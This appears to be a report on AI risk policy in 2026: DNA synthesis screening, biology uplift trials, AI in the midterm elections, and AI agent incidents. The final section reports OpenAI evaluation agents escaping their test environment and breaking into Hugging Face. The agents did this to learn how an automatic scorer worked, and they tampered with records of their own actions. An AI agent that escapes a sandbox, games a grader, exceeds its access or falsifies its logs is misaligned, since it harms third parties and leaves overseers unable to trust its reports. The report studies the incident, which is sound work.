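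The programs reliably recognised the natural proteins. They did much worse on the redesigned ones, and some programs missed far more than others. Their developers had built them to find close relatives of known sequences, and AI can design proteins that are less closely related.

Before publishing, the researchers warned suppliers and government officials and worked with the screening software's developers to improve it. The improved programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that the researchers considered most likely to work like the originals. This is resilience as Bernardi and colleagues use the term, and it didn't require restricting the design tools.

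About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through. The researchers used computers to estimate which variants would work but did not make the proteins, so the danger of the missed ones is unknown. Design tools will improve, so developers will have to repeat the exercise. Better software also has no effect at suppliers that do not screen orders.

### The rules in late 2026

American suppliers screened orders voluntarily for most of the technology's history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the government's first guidance to 2010. Industry turned that guidance into its own standards and updated them in 2017. A 2023 executive order on AI led to the first firm requirement, the 2024 framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding were to buy synthetic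 DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's conditions.

That requirement did not last, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. In the meantime, suppliers did not know what they would have to do, even though concern about AI and biology was growing.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
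|---|---|---|
| US national policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, through their suppliers | Issued, and in full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Suppliers more widely, whoever funds the customer | Proposed |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the European Union | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and their customers | Voluntary |

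NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new American policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

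The testing is an improvement because, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes, the government had relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will now set the standards and test both screening services and suppliers with mock attacks. New benchtop DNA synthesisers will have to refuse any job that an approved service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

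A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

But these requirements apply only where there is federal funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that many will. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen. The policy also does not cover benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

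NIST has a lot to do in less than a year, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure that NIST will get the money. A later president could also revise the policy, as Trump revised the previous one.

A law would be harder to undo and could cover private customers. Members of the House introduced their bill on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the House bill with the Senate bill early in 2027. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for every supplier, and NIST would test screening services against AI-designed sequences.

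Major American DNA makers support a law that would require screening across the whole US market. They have a commercial reason to, because the law would remove the price advantage of rivals that skip screening. Their support makes a law easier to pass, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks.

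The European Commission has proposed making screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member governments must agree before the proposal becomes law. Britain has guidance for suppliers on checking orders and customers, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread abroad anyway, because foreign companies will want to sell to American laboratories. This is plausible for large exporters, but less so for small suppliers with only local customers.

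Mandatory screening would count as a fairly extraordinary intervention under Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, because it is precautionary and nearly everyone it burdens is innocent. It differs from the June order against Anthropic mostly in degree and procedure. A biologist buying DNA for legitimate work would lose some time and privacy but still get the DNA, and Congress could debate the rule in public before it took effect.

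### Whether AI adds anything to the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk can be tested by comparing novices who have AI and the internet with novices who have only the internet. Two trials published in February 2026 made this comparison.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
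| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone with a harmless stand-in on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no scientific instructions from the researchers. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

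Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. People with AI succeeded at growing cells sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences.

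The trial may have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but make a tenfold improvement very unlikely for those models and those users.

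Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one condition and usually did one longer task. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

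The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests that people could get more help from AI as they learn to use it well. But the trial was small, and participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the internet is wrong about knowledge, because AI made a large difference to what novices could work out even though both groups had the internet. The comparison holds up better for laboratory work, where nobody has shown a clear increase in completed tasks with AI.

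But both trials used models from 2025, and laboratory work may be becoming less of a barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and found that leading models matched or exceeded experts. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA. A robot could make up for some of a novice's lack of manual skill, though somebody would still have to buy or rent it. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

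Newer evidence is limited. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection described a trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared two AI models with each other, it could not show how much either helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet.

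The signatories of the June letter saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", a passage that US senator Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House. If the signatories are right, controls on materials become more important, because they have to stop people who would once have lacked the necessary knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also support these controls, but from the opposite premise. The disagreement matters more for safeguards inside AI models. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating existing risks as AI risks and giving priority to AI-specific measures. The computer-based trial is a reason to keep the safeguards in models as well as the controls on materials.

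### If someone releases a pathogen

No screening system will stop every attack, so society also needs defences that work after a pathogen is released. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. All of them would also help against a natural pandemic, so they are among the clearest examples of no-regret measures.

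Monitoring for outbreaks gives people more time to respond. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak a week earlier means about 70% fewer people have caught the disease when the response begins. One method is to test sewage, which contains traces of viruses from people who have not yet seen a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national wastewater network in September 2020, which took about three years to cover roughly 40% of the population. In 2023 the CDC gave the company Verily a five-year testing contract worth up to $38 million.

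That is cheap compared with the cost of a pandemic, but most such testing looks for particular viruses and could miss an engineered one. Genetic surveillance can detect what those tests miss by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything unusual or spreading fast. It costs more, and somebody has to decide when a strange result justifies an alarm.

Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, because a good respirator filters an unknown virus as well as a known one. But factories cannot meet a sudden worldwide demand, so people need to have the equipment in advance. In March 2020, US officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need for a year of a severe pandemic.

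Vaccines take the longest. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by historical standards. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days, and estimated that its five-year plan from 2022 would cost $3.5 billion. Even 100 days is a long time when a disease spreads fast, and manufacturers then have to make and deliver billions of doses.

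A vaccine that already protected against a whole family of viruses would avoid much of the delay. In May 2025 the US health department announced a $500 million programme to develop such vaccines. It planned trials of a universal flu vaccine for 2026 and hoped for approval in 2029. Three months later it weakened another layer of defence when it began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

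### How well the layers add up

Toner rejects long-term nonproliferation, but agrees with its supporters that a single biological attack could kill thousands or millions of people. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience, because a society may not get the chance to correct its mistakes after such an attack.

Supporters of a layered defence reply that an attacker has to get past every layer. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building such a system now, when scientists have used AI to produce new viruses but nobody has shown that AI-enabled weapons work. If a DNA supplier, the difficulty of the laboratory work and the police each stop 80% of attempts, and they fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That is lower than the 1% chance of getting past a single defence that stops 99% of attempts.

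In practice, the layers do not fail independently, because the same attacker faces all of them. A trained scientist with a respectable employer is more likely to satisfy the supplier, succeed in the laboratory and avoid suspicion. As an illustration, if 5% of attackers could get past every layer, the overall success rate would be at least 5%, more than six times the estimate that assumes independence. AI could make the problem worse if it gave more people the skills of that 5%.

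Monitoring, masks and vaccines instead limit the number of deaths once an attack has begun, and they may also discourage attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), adds another deterrent, attribution, which is the ability to trace an attack to the people responsible. Neither deterrent would have much effect on someone who wanted only to cause chaos and did not expect to survive.

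The layers of defence also have to exist, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), the American system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some classes of threat. Toner does not think adaptation is certain to work, and says she would not like society's chances if several new dangers arrived within a few years. She supports delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time while defences improve. Such a delay has a further benefit in biology. Safeguards in AI models and checks at DNA suppliers fail for different reasons, so one may still catch an attacker who can deceive the other.

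## AI and information in the US midterm elections of 2026

Nobody can check everything people see and hear before an election, so defences against deception have to work through platforms, news organisations, election offices and voters. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 strained these defences. Campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements for the first time, and many voters asked chatbots about candidates or how to vote.

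### AI-made advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counts ads made or altered with AI. Its researchers follow news reports, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and watch for deepfakes. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) defines a deepfake as video that shows someone doing or saying something they did not. The table combines the first count, from that report, with the September count from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and the October count reported in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

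| Date of count in 2026 | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads.

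The Wesleyan counts are too low because they miss ads that nobody recognised as AI-made. They also do not measure deception, since they include ads that used AI for visuals without faking anyone's words or actions. The $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in political ad spending that the advertising tracker AdImpact had forecast for the whole cycle.

Some of the ads were deceptive. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, examined six that the group Citizens for Sanity posted about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist" in a scene that never took place. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), candidates of both parties had already used AI in the Texas primaries to mock opponents and dramatise attacks.

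The main responses were labels and fact-checks, and neither reached most of the audience. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). A fact-check comes out after the ad, and people who saw the ad may never read it. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported less than two weeks before the vote that the ads' effect on the election was still unknown.

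Kapoor and Narayanan studied 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and thought that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, since people welcome material that confirms what they already believe. The 2026 ads are partly consistent with these findings, because campaigns could always hire an actor or edit a quotation misleadingly. But the jump in spending suggests that AI made invented scenes much more attractive to professional advertisers. Many of these advertisers can at least be identified, which makes them easier to hold responsible than an anonymous account abroad.

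### How many voters asked AI

A poll of 2,140 adults in late September asked whether they had used AI for election information or planned to. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the results for AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC:

- 21% to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot;
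- 12% to find out how to vote;
- 10% to find out how to register;
- 10% to decide whom to vote for.

Estimates from other surveys range widely. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, while the National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five had used AI to look up election information. The AP-NORC question included people who only planned to use AI, and the three surveys worded their questions differently, so none of these figures is a reliable count of voters who relied on a chatbot.

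Most people who raise politics with a chatbot want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on collections of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of these asked for facts, such as the date of an election, than for advice on whom to support. The accuracy of routine answers therefore matters a great deal.

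### Wrong answers about voting

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe the largest test of those answers, which the non-profit commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The firm put common questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took the wording of the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters ask. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and state governorships.

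In an October sample of chatbot answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers contained such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

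Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, then about 0.7% of adults, or nearly two million people, would have received an answer that could mislead them. People can lose a vote this way even when nobody is trying to deceive them, though the real number who did is surely much smaller than two million, because many would have checked elsewhere or noticed the mistake, and some of the 12% only planned to ask.

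Other testers found quite different error rates, mostly because they asked different questions. Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked answers about voter eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting, and found that most types of answer were about 92% to 95% accurate, according to Bode and Groome. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May study, the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

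The *Washington Post* gave six chatbots a harder task, writing more than 3,000 voter guides that covered an address in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The chatbots left out the congressional district in 48% of the guides and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so about 11% of all the guides listed a House race in which the voter had no vote. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually left the district out. One ChatGPT guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

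Some errors came from websites made with AI. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT copied the wrong district from a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it, and corrected the page. Chatbots also repeated fake polling data. In October, Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found the firm's numbers in AI answers about 15 races. Several established poll aggregators had also accepted the numbers, so the failure began before the numbers reached the chatbots.

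Amazon found the cause of the errors in Alexa's voter guides and stopped offering the guides. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for the non-profit Democracy Works to supply official voting information, and their chatbots link to a trusted site below many answers, but these measures did not prevent the errors that the *Post* found. Jevin West of the University of Washington thinks that the links are a step in the right direction but that disclaimers do little because people don't check official sources.

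Under Bernardi and colleagues' framework, pausing the voter guides is avoidance and linking to an official site is defence. Remedy is almost impossible because nobody can vote after the polls close, so early testing is valuable, and it costs little. Election offices could help, but Bode and Groome cite a finding by Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology that these offices have little contact with AI companies and often lack the time or skill to use AI tools.

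### Provenance labels, watermarks and detectors

Three technical methods can help people tell where an image, recording or text came from.

**Provenance labels** are digitally signed records, attached to a file, of how it was made. The main standard, Content Credentials, lets the camera or AI program that made the file create and sign the record. Anyone can then check whether someone has altered the record. The record is easy to lose, because screenshots do not carry it and many platforms delete it on upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a description they had to open. A missing label also does not show that a file is fake, because most genuine files have none.

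**Watermarks** are inside the content. A language model chooses each word from several likely candidates. One kind of watermark uses a secret key to mark about half of the candidates "green" at each step, and nudges the model towards them. Someone with the key can then count the green words. Ordinary text of 200 words would have about 100, and the probability of reaching 140 by chance is around one in a hundred million. But in a 20-word post, the probability of reaching the same proportion by chance, with 14 green words, is almost 6%, which is far too high to accuse anyone. Image watermarks work in a similar way, by changing pixels too slightly for people to see.

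Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark, and anyone running an open-weight model can generate text without one. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could learn enough about several text watermarks, for less than $50, to remove or forge them more than 80% of the time. A campaign could forge a watermark to make an opponent's genuine statement look AI-generated.

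**Detectors** look for traces that AI generators leave behind, such as odd textures or unnatural speech. They need no cooperation from the company that made the generator. But they are trained on known fakes and often fail on new ones. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that circulated online in 2024 and found that open-source detectors performed 45% to 50% worse on them than in earlier tests.

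When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine videos. It would flag 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the flagged videos would be fake. A platform that removed every flagged video would remove about five genuine ones for each fake.

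The same detector is much more useful to a journalist who checks only suspicious videos. If 20% of those videos are fake, about 83% of the ones it flags will be fake. Detectors are therefore better suited to helping newsrooms and fact-checkers, who can investigate further, than to removing videos automatically.

### Training, warnings and corrections

Technical methods miss so much that people also need to judge material for themselves, and training can help. In 2025, Dominique Geissler and colleagues tested five short lessons, including written tips and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The best lesson improved people's ability to tell AI-made images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without making them trust real images less. This gain is useful, but participants knew they were looking for fakes, and it would probably be smaller for someone scrolling through a phone.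 Current tips also stop working once generators no longer make the mistakes that the tips teach people to spot.

Advance warnings, often called prebunking, prepare people for a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. In the best-known large field test, which Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran on YouTube in 2022, short videos improved recognition of manipulative techniques by about 5%. In 2025 John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested messages about elections in the United States and Brazil. Explaining in advance how officials keep elections secure increased confidence in the results and reduced belief in fraud. Election offices can prepare such explanations long before a particular fake appears.

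Telling people that a specific video is fake may not stop it from influencing them. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even when they had read and believed a warning that the video was fake.

On X, users can propose Community Notes, which are corrections that appear beside misleading posts. The platform shows a note only when people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts and estimated in 2025 that a note reduced further reposts by 46% and likes by 44%. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most of the spread had happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined proposed notes and found that X had published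 fewer than 10% of them. Requiring agreement protects the system from partisan abuse, but it also slows notes on the most divisive topics, which are common in elections.

### How well AI persuades

A chatbot can also change minds by arguing. In an experiment that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential race. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect that earlier researchers had measured for video ads. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

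Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* the same month on what makes AI models persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less than filling them with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

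Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policy, which shifted their opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label naming the message's author, but people who knew AI had written it changed their minds just as much as the rest.

These are large effects for politics, but participants had agreed to take part and pay attention. A campaign has to get voters to start a conversation with its chatbot, and most people avoid long political arguments. The finding is more worrying in the case of chatbots that people already use every day, because a company or government that quietly trained a popular one to favour a candidate would already have an audience. The 10% of adults who had used AI to decide whom to vote for, or planned to, would be the most exposed.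 Regular outside tests for political bias would be a more direct defence than teaching people to recognise AI.

### What the law requires

No federal law governs the use of AI in US elections, so the rules depend on the state. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes. Most of these laws require a disclosure or ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election. A 2025 Texas bill that would have required disclosures in political ads did not become law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of rules for the many ads with no disclosure of AI use.

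Courts have also limited what states can do. In 2024 California banned materially deceptive election content and, in a second law, required large platforms to block or label it. X sued, as did Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban because it violated freedom of speech, and the second law because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. When the judge suspended the ban in 2024, he suggested answering false speech with more speech, which is close to the argument for resilience. A narrow requirement to disclose AI in paid ads is more likely to survive in court than a ban, but it would not stop people who ignore the law.

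The European Union has made labelling a general duty. Under its AI Act, companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with some extra months for generators already on the market. Obvious satire and art need only a discreet disclosure. The EU could learn in the next few years whether widespread marking helps voters. The technical problems above will remain, since someone outside the EU can remove a mark or use an open-weight model that never adds one.

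### Paying for reliable news

Fact-checks, corrections and chatbot answers all depend on original reporting. In the seven-product test, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of citations, more than national outlets (10.8%) or campaign websites (4.6%). When the researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, the local and regional share rose to 31%. Yet a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper, which then loses the advertising or subscription revenue that pays for its reporting.

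For this reason, the free press belongs in Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience programme. Their proposals include public funding for journalism and letting news organisations bargain collectively with AI companies. A small newspaper has little power to refuse a company that can use thousands of other sources, but many newspapers together could demand payment. American newspapers that negotiate as a group risk breaking competition law, so Congress would have to grant an exemption.

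Other countries have tried to make search engines and social media companies bargain with publishers over payment for news. Australia's 2021 bargaining code led Google and Meta to sign deals worth roughly 200 million Australian dollars a year. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on its platforms there and was still doing so during the 2025 federal election. An AI company could respond to a similar law by no longer using news, which would make its answers worse. Bargaining also tends to favour large publishers, unless the law reserves money for small ones.

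Public funding can support reporting that no company will pay for, but it gives politicians a way to punish critics. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting. Funding that goes automatically to any qualifying outlet, such as a tax credit for employing local reporters, is harder to use as a threat than an annual grant.

### Distrust of genuine material

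If voters keep hearing that any video could be fake, they may stop believing real ones. Politicians can exploit this by calling a true recording a deepfake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. False claims of misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about a scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so such claims may now work better against video.

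Measures against misinformation can also reduce trust in accurate information. In a 2024 study in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and similar measures reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true.

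A course that makes people more sceptical of all news can do more harm than good, because most news is true. For example, a person who sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and believes 70% of the true stories and 40% of the false, judges 69.5 of the 100 correctly on average. If a course lowers both rates by ten percentage points, to 60% and 30%, that person believes fewer false stories but judges only 60.5 of the 100 correctly.

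This is a strong argument against general warnings to trust nothing, but not against every defence. In tests by Geissler and colleagues, lessons helped people get better at spotting fakes without losing trust in real images, and researchers can measure both effects before a government pays for a campaign. Signed records from cameras also give photographers some proof that a picture is real. But if people come to expect that proof, they may wrongly doubt a witness who filmed something important on an old phone.

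## Reporting the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several leading companies attacked other organisations' computers. Most of the evidence about such an attack is in the logs of the company running the agent, so outsiders depended heavily on these companies to explain what had happened. Researchers need no such help to count AI-made election ads or test chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about how people use AI and how it fails, and the incidents are therefore a good test of that aim.

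### Five ways to reduce uncertainty

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor announce five approaches but give headings to only four. The list is complete if cooperation between rival camps, which they discuss under research funding, counts as the fifth:

- fund research on AI's risks, especially on how people misuse it in practice;
- monitor how people use AI and how it fails;
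- tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help policymakers;
- ask of every AI policy whether it would make evidence easier or harder to get;
- combine existing findings, and have researchers who disagree run studies together.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses failures that journalists do not hear about or do not find interesting.

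"Evidence-seeking policies" could fill some of these gaps. A reporting requirement makes companies disclose failures. Whistleblower protection lets employees reveal, without losing their jobs, what their company has kept quiet. A safe harbour protects outside researchers from legal action if they test AI systems in good faith.

The fourth approach can support either publishing a model's weights or keeping the model closed. Publishing the weights helps independent researchers study the model, but a company that keeps its model closed can record what the model does. Investigators of the year's best-known incident relied on such records.

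### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected it earlier that week. The intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but did not know whose AI agents had carried out the intrusion.

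OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how the companies worked out the connection on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

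In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on its own systems. OpenAI did not make clear that its alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

CyberScoop reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that models being evaluated ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

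OpenAI then took the unusual step of giving outsiders access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without authorisation, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

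OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and spent nearly all their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept them as legitimate. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they also tampered with records of their own actions. A company that believed OpenAI's explanation might simply guard its answer sheets better, but the investigators' findings suggest that it also cannot fully trust its agents' own records.

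OpenAI chose the investigators and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left the exact instructions it had given the agents out of its own report.

### RubyGems

RubyGems distributes free software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May, someone began flooding it with malicious packages. The next day, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team reported a major attack and said RubyGems had paused new sign-ups. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, describing a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". By 13 May RubyGems had stopped the attack, apparently without knowing that AI agents were involved.

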